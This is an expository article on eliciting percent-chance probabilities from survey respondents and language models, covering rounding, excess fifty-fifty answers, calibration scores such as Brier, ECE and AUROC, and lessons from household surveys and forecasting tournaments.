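# Asking language models for probabilities: what survey research on human expectations teaches

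## How people and language models are asked for probabilities

A percent-chance question asks for the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow or losing your job within a year, as a number from 0 to 100. Economists have asked households such questions in large surveys since the early 1990s. Computer scientists have more recently begun asking them of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models generate text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then drawing one. Whether the answer comes from a person or a model, the researcher has to decide what the number represents.

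### Percent-chance questions in surveys

For decades most economists preferred to infer expectations from behaviour rather than ask about them. Charles Manski, an economist who did much to end that habit, argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that a choice depends on both what a person wants and what the person expects, so researchers often can't separate the two from the choice alone. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A player who offers half may value fairness, or may be selfish and expect smaller offers to be rejected. To tell which, the researcher has to ask what the player expects.

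Other social scientists did ask, but in words. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked workers whether losing their job in the next twelve months was "very likely, fairly likely, not too likely, or not at all likely". Manski objected that one respondent's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely", and that a single respondent may use the same phrase differently for different events. Four options are also too few to capture much of what a person could report. Thomas Juster, another economist, had similarly argued in 1966 that a shopper who answers "yes" when asked about plans to buy a car reports only that the probability is high enough to make "yes" a better answer than "no". Juster proposed asking for the probability itself, on a scale with steps such as "Probably (7 in 10)". Economists made little use of his suggestion for about twenty-five years.

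Manski and Jeff Dominitz designed one of the surveys that asked for numerical probabilities, the Survey of Economic Expectations. Its interviewers asked workers for "the percent chance that you will lose your job" over the next twelve months, and then for the percent chance that, if they did, their next job would be at least as good. Unlike verbal answers, numerical ones can be used in calculations. A worker who answers 20 and 60 has implied a 20 × 40/100 = 8 percent chance of losing the job and not finding one as good. Researchers can also check whether a person's answers obey the rules of probability, and compare them with how often the events happen. The interviewers began with a practice question about rain and a short script about the scale, which used 45 or 55, not 50, to illustrate a "pretty even chance".

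Much of the later evidence comes from two American surveys. The Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years, has asked probability questions since it began in 1992. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) reports between 22 and 38 such questions in each wave from 2002 to 2014, including the chances of living to 75 and of leaving an inheritance. The script in the survey's *Section P* (2020) defines 0 as "absolutely no chance" and 100 as "absolutely sure to happen".

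The Federal Reserve Bank of New York launched the Survey of Consumer Expectations in 2013. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) describes a monthly internet survey of about 1,300 household heads, who each take part for up to a year. For some questions, respondents give the percent chance of a single event, such as the stock market being higher in twelve months. For inflation, they give a percent chance for each of several intervals, such as 4 to 8 percent.

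### Three ways to get a probability from a model

A researcher can ask a model how likely an event in the world is, as in a survey, or how likely it is that the model's own answer to a question is correct. Much of the work on "confidence" in language models is of the second kind. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the methods into three groups and illustrate them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

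The simplest method is to ask for a number and read it from the reply. This number is the stated probability, also called verbalized confidence in the machine-learning literature. For example, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ask the model for its best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right.

A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can instead compute a token confidence. One version asks whether the Fincher claim is true or false and takes the probability of the token "True". Kim and Kang take the geometric mean over the tokens of the answer, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. If "David" has probability 0.9 and "Fincher" then has 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Another version looks at the number the model is about to write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating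 Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formula for the moment just after the model has written "0.", when the next token is a digit *d*:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

Here *P(d)* is the probability of each digit, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add to 1, and adding 0.05 moves each digit to the middle of its range. With probabilities of 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9, the confidence is 0.82, although the most likely digit is 7.

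The third method asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it gives each answer. If 95 replies out of 100 name Fincher, the confidence is 95 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this takes one call to the model per sample, while a stated probability or a token confidence takes a single call. The method also suits some questions badly. Like Juster's shopper, a forecaster who gives an event a 60 percent chance but must answer yes or no can reasonably say yes every time, which would put the confidence at 100 percent.

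Each method also requires choices about the prompt, the scale, the order of the questions, the sampling and the scoring, which together make up the elicitation protocol.

### From the question to the stated number

Survey researchers usually reason about an answer with a small measurement model, a chain of four terms:

question → underlying belief → response rule → stated number

The underlying belief is the probability that the answer is supposed to report. The response rule turns that belief into an answer the respondent is willing to give. Someone who believes the probability is 37 percent will answer 35 if they round to the nearest 5 and 40 if they round to the nearest 10. A researcher who knows the rounding unit can infer the belief only to within a range. If someone who rounds to the nearest 10 answers 40, their belief could be anywhere between 35 and 45. Giustinelli and colleagues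 treat survey answers as intervals for this reason. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, include rounding, refusals and a special tendency to answer 50 in one statistical model. A response artifact is a pattern that comes from the question or the response rule rather than from the beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carry the same idea over to models. They put many differently framed questions about one case to a model and suppose that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the replies. Each question has its own response rule. For a stated probability *a* the rule is a random draw:

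$$a\mid z\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big)$$

The draws average *z*, and they scatter less as φ grows. With *z* = 0.7 and φ = 20, the replies average 70 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because replies average *z* by assumption, a model that pulled all its numbers toward the middle would receive a more moderate *z*.

Whether a language model has any belief behind the probability it states is an open question. Manski's later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, covers doubts about whether even people hold well-defined probabilities, but a person who answers 70 at least has beliefs of some kind. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model learns to reproduce human text, so "75%" may be what a person would have written there, rather than a report of anything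 inside the model.

Keeling and Street also doubt that the three methods would find such beliefs if they existed. A stated number is one of several the model could have given. Counts over repeated samples depend on the temperature, a user-chosen setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same model gives the favoured answer 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent of the time, and near temperature zero it does so practically always. They see temperature 1 as the natural choice because it is typically the value used in training, but that does not show that the counts follow a belief. Token probabilities apply to strings of text, not to claims, and one claim can be worded in many ways.

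Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, raises another possibility, that reported confidence reflects how committed the model is to its answer. A number could report that commitment accurately and still mislead anyone who reads it as the probability that the answer is right.

One way to test whether a model's stated probability reports a belief is to compare it with the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision on the same case in another. If the probability reports a belief, the decisions should shift systematically as it rises. Once the probability is known, the decision should also carry no further information about what is true. If it does, the model had information that its stated probability left out. The test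 is demanding, but passing it shows only that the model behaves like something with that belief, which may be enough for many purposes.

### Three patterns that look alike

A focal answer is a value, such as 0, 50 or 100, that respondents give far more often than nearby values. Some 50s may be fifty-fifty answers, which mean "I do not know" rather than a probability of one half. Heaping occurs when answers cluster on round values, such as multiples of 5 or 10. Shrinkage toward 50 occurs when all answers are pulled toward the middle of the scale.

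An invented example with 100 respondents shows how these differ. Their beliefs fall into five groups of 20. Each cell of the table gives the height of one histogram bar and its position on the scale.

| Pattern | Bar 1 | Bar 2 | Bar 3 | Bar 4 | Bar 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, reported exactly | 20 at 12 | 20 at 32 | 20 at 50 | 20 at 68 | 20 at 88 |
| Excess at exactly 50 | 15 at 12 | 15 at 32 | 40 at 50 | 15 at 68 | 15 at 88 |
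| Heaping on multiples of 10 | 20 at 10 | 20 at 30 | 20 at 50 | 20 at 70 | 20 at 90 |
| Shrinkage by half | 20 at 31 | 20 at 41 | 20 at 50 | 20 at 59 | 20 at 69 |

In the second row, five people from each of the outer groups answered 50 because they were unsure what to say. Their answers don't show what they believe, while everyone else's are still exact. Heaping moves each answer a little, here by two points at most. It can also make the bar at 50 taller, since 46 and 53 both become 50 when rounded to the nearest ten, so a tall bar there does not prove that anyone meant "I do not know".

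Shrinkage is harder to detect because it doesn't make any bar taller or produce unusually round values. The last row could also come from 100 people who hold moderate beliefs and report them exactly. To tell the difference, a researcher needs information beyond the answers, usually a record of which events happened.

### Scoring the numbers

The usual scores all compare stated probabilities with outcomes. Here *p* is the stated probability, as a fraction, and *y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was correct) and 0 if not.

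Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For every value of *p*,

$$\Pr(y=1\mid p)=p$$

A forecaster is calibrated at 0.7 if seven of ten events given that probability happen. If only five happen, the 0.7 forecasts are 0.2 too high.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

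A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.04, and a forecast of 0.6 for an event that does not happen has a squared error of 0.36. The Brier score for the pair is the average of the two, 0.20. Answering 0.5 to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

Squaring the errors encourages honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes *b* and states *p* expects a penalty of *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which equals *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)². The second term is zero only when *p* = *b*, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Survey researchers rarely pay respondents by such a rule. Manski notes that they would have to verify every outcome, which is often impractical. According to Yamin and colleagues, it is hard to offer a model a credible incentive at all.

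Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the form that Kim and Kang use, with *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *n* answers in bin *b*,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\rvert$$

Suppose a model gives five answers with 0.9 confidence and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

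AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With *n*₁ correct answers *i*, *n*₀ wrong answers *j*, and ties counting one half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

For example, two correct answers might have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5.

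A model can score perfectly on ECE and no better than chance on AUROC. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 0.6 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Artifacts also affect the measures differently. Shrinkage doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, but it can change ECE and the Brier score a great deal. Rounding and extra answers of 50 percent create ties, which can change AUROC too.

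### What people do with the numbers

Researchers use these measures to score models as forecasters. They also use forecasting questions to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this with questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark covering future political, economic, technological and social events.

Developers can also use confidence to decide when a system should reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Suppose the system answers only when its reported confidence is 70 or above. The shrinkage in the table would turn a belief of 88 into a report of 69, so the system would not answer, while heaping would turn a belief of 68 into a report of 70, so it would. Kim and Kang advise setting any such threshold with the same prompt that the system will use.

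Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose two models both assign an internal probability of 88 percent to events that happen 88 percent of the time. If one model's answer is 88 percent and the other's is 69 percent, their expected Brier scores are about 0.106 and 0.142. A leaderboard would rank the first model well ahead, although the two differ only in their response rules.

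## Rounded answers in household surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most people use only a few of the 101 whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2006, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study asked 6,713 people for the chance that they would live to 75. About 22 percent answered 50, and another 20 percent answered 0 or 100. Another 38 percent gave other multiples of 10, and 14 percent gave other multiples of 5, such as 35 or 85. Roughly 1 percent gave a number that was not a multiple of 5, and 4 percent gave no number. These figures come from a thesis by Ying (2017), which repeats the analysis in Manski and Molinari's *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), one of the first systematic studies of this kind of rounding.

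### Finding a person's rounding unit

A single answer isn't enough to tell how a person rounds. Someone who says 30 may be rounding to the nearest 10, to the nearest 5, or not at all. Manski and Molinari therefore looked at all the answers each person gave in the 2006 survey, which had 38 questions on health, money and the economy. Few people heard all 38, because many questions applied only to some respondents. A person who answers 20, 50, 70 and 100 probably rounds to the nearest 10, so the 50 stands for a belief between 45 and 55. If a person only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, a 50 could stand for anything between 25 and 75.

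The totals also suggest that people round to different units. Apart from 0, 50 and 100, the scale has eight multiples of 10 and ten other multiples of 5. If everyone rounded to the nearest 5, the two sets should receive similar numbers of answers. In Ying's figures, the multiples of 10 receive more than twice as many answers as the other multiples of 5 on every question.

Giustinelli and colleagues later sorted the 17,191 respondents of the 2006 wave by the least rounded answer each gave, once using all the questions and once using only the twelve that appeared in every wave from 2002 to 2014.

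| Finest answer given | All 2006 questions (% of people) | Twelve repeated questions (% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0 or 100 only | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| 0, 50 or 100 only | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Another multiple of 10 | 26.3 | 40.9 |
| Another multiple of 5 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
| 1–4 or 96–99 | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| Any other number | 3.9 | 1.4 |

Very few people use only 0, 50 and 100, at least when they answer many questions. But the two columns describe the same people, and they differ because each extra question gives a person another chance to use a finer number. A single answer of 35 puts someone in the "multiple of 5" row even if all their other answers are multiples of 10, so the table makes people look more precise than they usually are.

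### Stable habits, with finer answers near the ends

People tend to round the same way years later. Giustinelli and colleagues found that 41 to 44 percent of respondents stayed in the same row of the table from one wave to the next, and that about 80 percent stayed in the same row or moved to a neighbouring one. They call this stability remarkable, but much of the 80 percent could arise by chance, because two rows hold three-quarters of the respondents. If people's rows in 2006 and 2008 were unrelated, about 30 percent would still land in the same row both times, and about 70 percent in the same or a neighbouring one. The actual figures for those years were 41 and 79 percent. So the habit lasts, but either it is only moderately strong or the sorting rule is too crude to show its full strength.

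Because people's rounding habits last, the researchers could pool the seven waves, for an average of 107 answers per person. They estimated two rounding units for each person, one for the tails (below 25 and above 75) and one for the centre. They now required at least two supporting answers, rather than one, to assign a unit. For example, a person who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to questions about money rounds to the nearest 5 in the tails and to the nearest 10 in the centre.

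About half of the respondents gave finer answers in the tails than in the centre, and only about 5 percent did the reverse. The pattern was strongest for personal finances, where the shares were 61 and 3 percent. For the general economy, they were 40 and 6 percent.

This may be partly because more answers fall in the tails. Most people think it very likely or very unlikely that they will leave an inheritance, so they have more chances to use a fine number there. A question about whether mutual funds would rise over the next year is a better test because its answers are spread more evenly. The values 10, 20, 80 and 90 together made up 18.5 percent of the answers, and 30, 40, 60 and 70 made up 19.3 percent. Finer numbers were rare throughout the scale but still more common in the tails. The values 5, 15, 85 and 95 made up 2.5 percent of answers, against 1.4 percent for 35, 45, 55 and 65. Numbers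 that are not multiples of 5 made up 0.8 percent in the tails and 0.1 percent in the centre.

The values 25 and 75 are also unusually common. They made up 8.2 percent of the pooled answers to the question about living to 75, while 35, 45, 55 and 65 together made up 1.0 percent. Some respondents evidently think in quarters. If a person uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, an answer of 25 could stand for any belief from 12.5 to 37.5, so treating it as rounded to the nearest 5 would be a serious mistake.

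Respondents with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less, and those over 80 rounded more than those in their fifties.

### Why people round

Manski and Molinari proposed two reasons why people round their answers. Some people may round to make communication easier, saying 40 when they think 37. Others may have only partial knowledge and think "around 40", so there is no more exact number to recover. People may also round to save effort or to signal that they are unsure. Because of this possible signaling, some economists have used the share of round answers as a measure of public uncertainty.

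Giustinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the response patterns alone can't separate these explanations. There are some signs of convention, such as the popularity of 25 and 75, which fits the everyday phrases "one in four" and "three in four". The interviewers' script, which Ying reproduces, may also encourage round numbers, since its examples are a 10 percent and an 80 percent chance of rain. Customs may also differ between places. In a similar survey of older Europeans in 2006, multiples of 10 were roughly ten times as common as other multiples of 5, compared with two to five times for most of the American questions. But the questions were not identical, so the difference may not be cultural.

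The evidence that people round out of low effort is less direct. *Video in Survey Interviews* treats rounding as a sign of less thoughtful answering, and reports that more people rounded at least once in live video interviews than in a web survey. The questions were about numerical facts, not probabilities, but the result suggests that how a survey is conducted can change how much people round, regardless of what they know.

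The most direct way to learn why people round is to ask them. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, did so in the German central bank's household survey of July 2024. Respondents had to spread 100 percent over several ranges of future inflation, and 92 percent of households used only multiples of 5. Dovern and Glas then asked everyone who had used at least one such multiple for their main reason. The 2,174 households answered as follows.

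| Main reason for rounding | Households (%) |
|---|---|
| The rounded values are my actual expectations | 41.1 |
| To simplify the answer | 24.1 |
| Uncertain about the answer | 14.2 |
| To save time | 6.6 |
| Another reason | 4.1 |
| Unfamiliar with probability | 3.7 |
| Would rather not have answered | 3.6 |
| Unfamiliar with inflation | 2.6 |

Only one household in seven gave uncertainty as its reason for rounding. Dovern and Glas then compared these reasons with how uncertain each household's forecast was, measured by how widely it had spread its 100 percent. Households that rounded more tended to be more uncertain, as earlier studies had found. But those who said they had rounded because of uncertainty were no more uncertain than the rest, with a difference of 0.02 percentage points and a standard error of 0.11. People who said they were unfamiliar with probability had wider forecasts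 than average. Among professional forecasters, those who round more are less uncertain, according to earlier work that Dovern and Glas cite.

These results make the share of round answers a poor measure of uncertainty, at least on its own, but they don't rule out that uncertainty contributes to rounding. People may not know why they rounded, or may prefer a reason that sounds better, and Dovern and Glas cite a laboratory experiment in which uncertainty did cause more rounding. The most popular reason, that the round number is the person's actual expectation, is also ambiguous. Someone whose most exact idea is "about 30" can truthfully give that reason, so the 41 percent may include many people with vague beliefs as well as people who really mean 30. The format probably matters too, since numbers that have to add up to 100 are easier to manage in tens.

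### What coarser numbers cost a forecaster

Rounding can mislead a researcher even when each error is small. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who round to the nearest 25 and believe their chances of living past 75 are 37 and 38 percent. The first answers 25 and the second 50. If the second person works slightly more hours, a researcher who treats the answers as exact will conclude that a large difference in expectations has almost no effect on work.

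Researchers can directly measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded, because they know what happened. The Good Judgment Project was a forecasting team in a series of tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Its volunteers gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) rounded 764,448 of these forecasts, made by 1,718 people on 288 questions. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recomputed the Brier score.

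The bin counts match the vocabulary of intelligence reports. Phrases such as "we judge that" give two bins, likely and unlikely. Low, moderate and high confidence give three, and official lists of words such as "unlikely" and "very likely" give seven. A forecast of 90 percent becomes 75 percent with two bins, 83 with three and 93 with seven. With two or three bins, scores got worse on 86 percent of the questions.

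The published version, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), extends the test to 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions. The table gives the average percentage increase in the Brier score per question, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of participants in a tournament year.

| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
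|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5 (0.2) | 5.9 (3.6) | 15.0 (9.9) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3 (2.4) | 17.8 (11.0) | 48.6 (30.1) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4 (10.2) | 236.1 (54.7) | 562.0 (141.7) |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9 (1.2) | 11.8 (7.3) | 31.4 (22.1) |

Rounding reduces accuracy more for better forecasters, which makes sense because their forecasts contain more information to lose. But the percentages for superforecasters are enormous partly because their Brier scores on many questions were close to zero, so even a small increase was large in percentage terms. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it does not happen. The squared error is 0.0004. With two bins, the 2 percent becomes 25 percent and the squared error rises to 0.0625, which is 156 times as large but still modest. The medians are a better guide to the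 typical question, and by that measure rounding to seven bins still made superforecasters' scores 10 percent worse.

Rounding forecasts to seven bins barely reduced accuracy for most participants. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts below 14 or above 86 percent, rounding improved the median score by 0.5 percent, probably because people were overconfident. If events that people call 2 percent likely happen 8 percent of the time, rounding the forecast to 7 percent brings it closer to the actual frequency. Superforecasters, by contrast, lost accuracy in all seven bins, with median losses ranging from 1 percent in the middle to 32 percent at the ends.

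About a quarter of the forecasters' numbers were not multiples of 5, compared with 1 or 2 percent of household answers to most questions in the Health and Retirement Study. To see how much of this precision was informative, the researchers rounded the forecasts into bins and looked for the smallest number of bins at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, which makes each bin about 9 percentage points wide. Finer distinctions may still have been informative, since a real loss can be too small to detect. Forecasters who had an hour's training or worked in a team could support more bins. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for skill, and neither did a habit of using numbers that are not multiples of 10, such as 37 instead of 40.

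### The expected loss from rounding

A short calculation shows why ordinary rounding costs so little under the Brier score. A forecaster who believes *b* and states *p* expects an extra penalty of (*p* − *b*)². Suppose the forecaster is calibrated and rounds to the nearest multiple of *w*. Suppose also that beliefs spread evenly between the points where the rounded answer changes. The rounding error *e* is then equally likely to take any value from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, and the average extra penalty is

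$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}e^2\,de=\frac{w^2}{12}$$

Because squaring removes the sign of an error, the result also holds at the ends of the scale, where errors run in only one direction. For comparison, exact reports have an expected Brier score of 1/6, or about 0.167, if beliefs are spread evenly over the whole scale.

| Rounding unit *w* | Average extra penalty | Largest extra penalty | Average as a share of 1/6 |
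|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.0052 | 0.0156 | 3.1% |

Doubling the rounding unit quadruples the loss. A forecaster who says 40 instead of 37 therefore loses almost nothing, while one who answers only in multiples of 25 has a small but noticeable loss.

The same formula applies to the midpoints of equal bins. It predicts losses of about 1 percent with seven bins, 6 percent with three and 12.5 percent with two, close to the average losses of the untrained forecasters who worked alone. It fails badly for superforecasters, because their beliefs clustered near 0 and 100 instead of spreading evenly, and there a bin's midpoint is far from most of the forecasts inside it. With two bins, rounding a belief of 2 percent causes a loss of 0.053, while the formula gives 0.021. Rounding the same belief to the nearest multiple of 10 turns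 it into 0 and causes a loss of only 0.0004.

That last step is harmless only under the Brier score. Many researchers use the logarithmic score instead, in which the penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who said 50 percent pays 0.69 whatever happens, and one who said 1 percent pays 4.6 if the event occurs. At 0 percent the penalty is infinite. The expected extra penalty for stating *p* while believing *b* is

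$$b\ln\frac{b}{p}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-p}\;\approx\;\frac{(p-b)^2}{2b(1-b)}$$

The approximation holds when the error is small compared with both *b* and 1 − *b*. Its denominator shrinks as *b* approaches 0 or 1, so an error of a given size adds more to the expected penalty there. Rounding 48 percent to 50 adds about 0.0008. Rounding 2 percent to 0 is also a two-point error, but it makes the expected penalty infinite, because the event has a 2 percent chance of happening and the penalty is infinite if it does. Under the Brier score, each error adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty.

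Finer answers in the tails make sense under logarithmic loss, because the rounding unit has to shrink in proportion to √(*b*(1 − *b*)) to keep the loss about the same across the scale. A unit of 10 points at 50 percent then corresponds to about 4 points at 5 percent, which is not far from the habit of rounding to tens in the centre and fives in the tails. Nobody paid the survey respondents by a logarithmic score, so this can't explain why they round this way, but they lose less information than they would by rounding to tens everywhere.

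The danger lies in answers of 0 and 100 percent, which made up 19 percent of the tournament forecasts and 43 percent of the answers when the Health and Retirement Study asked about moving to a nursing home. To use the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0 to 1 percent and every 100 to 99 percent. With that change, a person who believes the probability is 2 percent but answers 0 expects an extra penalty of about 0.004. If they had replaced 0 with 0.1 percent instead, the expected extra penalty would have been about 0.041. A comparison between forecasters who often say 0 and forecasters who rarely do can therefore depend on a replacement value that neither group chose.

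## What people mean when they answer 50 percent

Some of the many 50 percent answers in surveys come from rounding. Others may come from people who have no idea what the probability is and answer 50 because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday phrase for not knowing.

### Even odds or no idea

*Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations* (Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2017) describes interviews in which teenagers thought aloud while answering percent-chance questions. One teenager, asked about the chance of getting HIV from sex, said "I guess it's up in the air (...) a fifty-fifty chance". Another said "I don't know, fifty-fifty", and explained that a condom could always break. Both seem to have meant that infection might or might not happen, rather than that it happens half the time.

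Some people who answer 50 percent mean that the event is as likely as not, and they would give a lower number for a less likely event. Others have no idea, and may say 50 about a rare disease as readily as about a coin toss. Language models learn from text that contains "50 percent", but only experiments on models can show whether they also give that answer in place of an estimate.

Fifty-fifty answers distort averages most when the event is rare. In 1997, an American survey asked roughly 3,500 people aged 15 and 16 how likely they were to die within a year and by age 20. The average answers were 18 and 20 percent, although the actual risk was below 0.1 percent a year. The medians were only about 10 percent, and Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff attribute the gap to an excess of 50s. For example, if 75 teenagers give answers that average 10 percent and another 25 say 50 because they have no idea,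 the average for all 100 is 20 percent.

But the 50s can't explain all of the error. Even the median answer was about a hundred times the actual risk of dying in the coming year. And among teenagers who gave different answers to the two questions, a third said they were more likely to die in the shorter period than in the longer one, which is impossible. Critics used the mortality answers to argue against numerical probability questions in general. The survey dropped all its expectation questions for several waves and later brought them back without the ones about dying.

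### Changing the scale and the wording

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed too many 50s in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, they compared open-ended questions, where people supply their own number, with a scale that displayed the possible answers. The excess appeared with the open-ended questions and vanished with the scale. If the extra 50s came from people's beliefs, they should have appeared in both formats.

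The comparison shows that the format produces the extra 50s, but it is less direct evidence of what the people who gave them were thinking. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin's explanation is that an open-ended question lets people answer with the phrase "fifty-fifty", while a visible scale makes them treat 50 as one position among many. A scale could also reduce the number of 50s by suggesting numbers that people would not have thought of, in which case some of the new answers would be no better informed than the 50s they replaced.

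The wording of the question also affects how often people answer 50. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied a large sample of adolescents and adults. Some questions were about the risk to one person, such as "What is the chance that you will catch the flu this winter?" Others were about a population, such as "What percentage of people will catch the flu this winter?" (These examples are invented.) People answered 50 less often when the question was about a population. This fits the explanation that the phrase "fifty-fifty" leads people to answer 50, because it is a natural reply to the first question but an odd one to the second.

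The drawback of the population wording is that it measures a different belief. A healthy person may believe that 20 percent of people will catch the flu but that their own chance is 5 percent. An economist who wants to predict whether that person will get vaccinated needs the person's estimate of their own chance.

In the same study, children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers gave more 50s, as did people thinking about events they felt little control over. These differences fit the idea that 50 often expresses a lack of knowledge, but they could also arise if the same people round more.

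Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, ran a larger test of the response scale in an online survey of a nationally representative Dutch sample. The questions covered dying, getting the flu and other health events. Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned each respondent to one of three formats:

- an open-ended question, where the respondent typed a number from 0 to 100
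- a visual line running from 0 to 100 percent
- the same line with a magnifier that appeared when the respondent clicked on it

Both visual formats reduced the share of 50s, and the effect was strongest among people with low numeracy. They also reduced answers of 0 and 100. The phrase "fifty-fifty" can't explain that second drop, so a visible line probably discourages coarse answers in general.

A line might also produce fewer 50s because someone who wants to answer 50 may accidentally stop at 49. *Touching beliefs*, a study of probability questions on touchscreens, compares a slider with a method in which people use beans to show how likely an event is. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted slider answers within 2.5 points of 50 as 50s. Without such an adjustment, a visual scale can seem to reduce 50 answers when it has only shifted them to neighbouring numbers.

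A better test is whether the answers become more accurate. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that stated probabilities correlated significantly with people's health behaviour and outcomes under all three formats. Where the formats differed, the visual ones seemed slightly better. Moving a few answers from 50 to 49 would hardly change a correlation, so some people probably did give more informative answers. The gain was small, however. Respondents at both levels of numeracy rated the survey with the plain line highest.

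Extra 50s also appear when people interpret a probability that someone else gives them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. The excess of 50s was smaller when people saw a number, with or without words, than when they saw only words.

### Asking people what their 50 meant

Experiments can show that a format produces too many 50s, but they don't identify which people meant "I don't know", and neither does a histogram of the answers. Suppose the beliefs of 100 people are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and everyone rounds to the nearest 50. About 25 people will answer 0, 50 will answer 50 and 25 will answer 100. Now suppose that in another group of 100, 25 people are sure the event won't happen, 25 are sure it will, and 50 have no idea and answer 50. The two histograms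 will be nearly identical, even though every 50 in the second group means "I don't know".

A follow-up question can separate the groups. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012), Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years. They then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or the person did not know the chances. People were more likely to say they did not know after answering 50 than after giving other numbers.

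The follow-up also helped to explain why people with less education and lower numeracy answered 50 more often. They were more likely to say "don't know", and this statistically accounted for the link. This makes it less likely that they were merely rounding more than other people.

Since the follow-up answer is also a self-report, Bruine de Bruin and Carman checked it against other facts. A person's chance of surviving ten years should depend on age and health. The probabilities that people called good estimates correlated more strongly with their age, diseases and visits to specialists than did those marked "don't know". People who said they did not know were therefore not just being modest, but their numbers could still contain some information, since a weaker correlation need not be zero.

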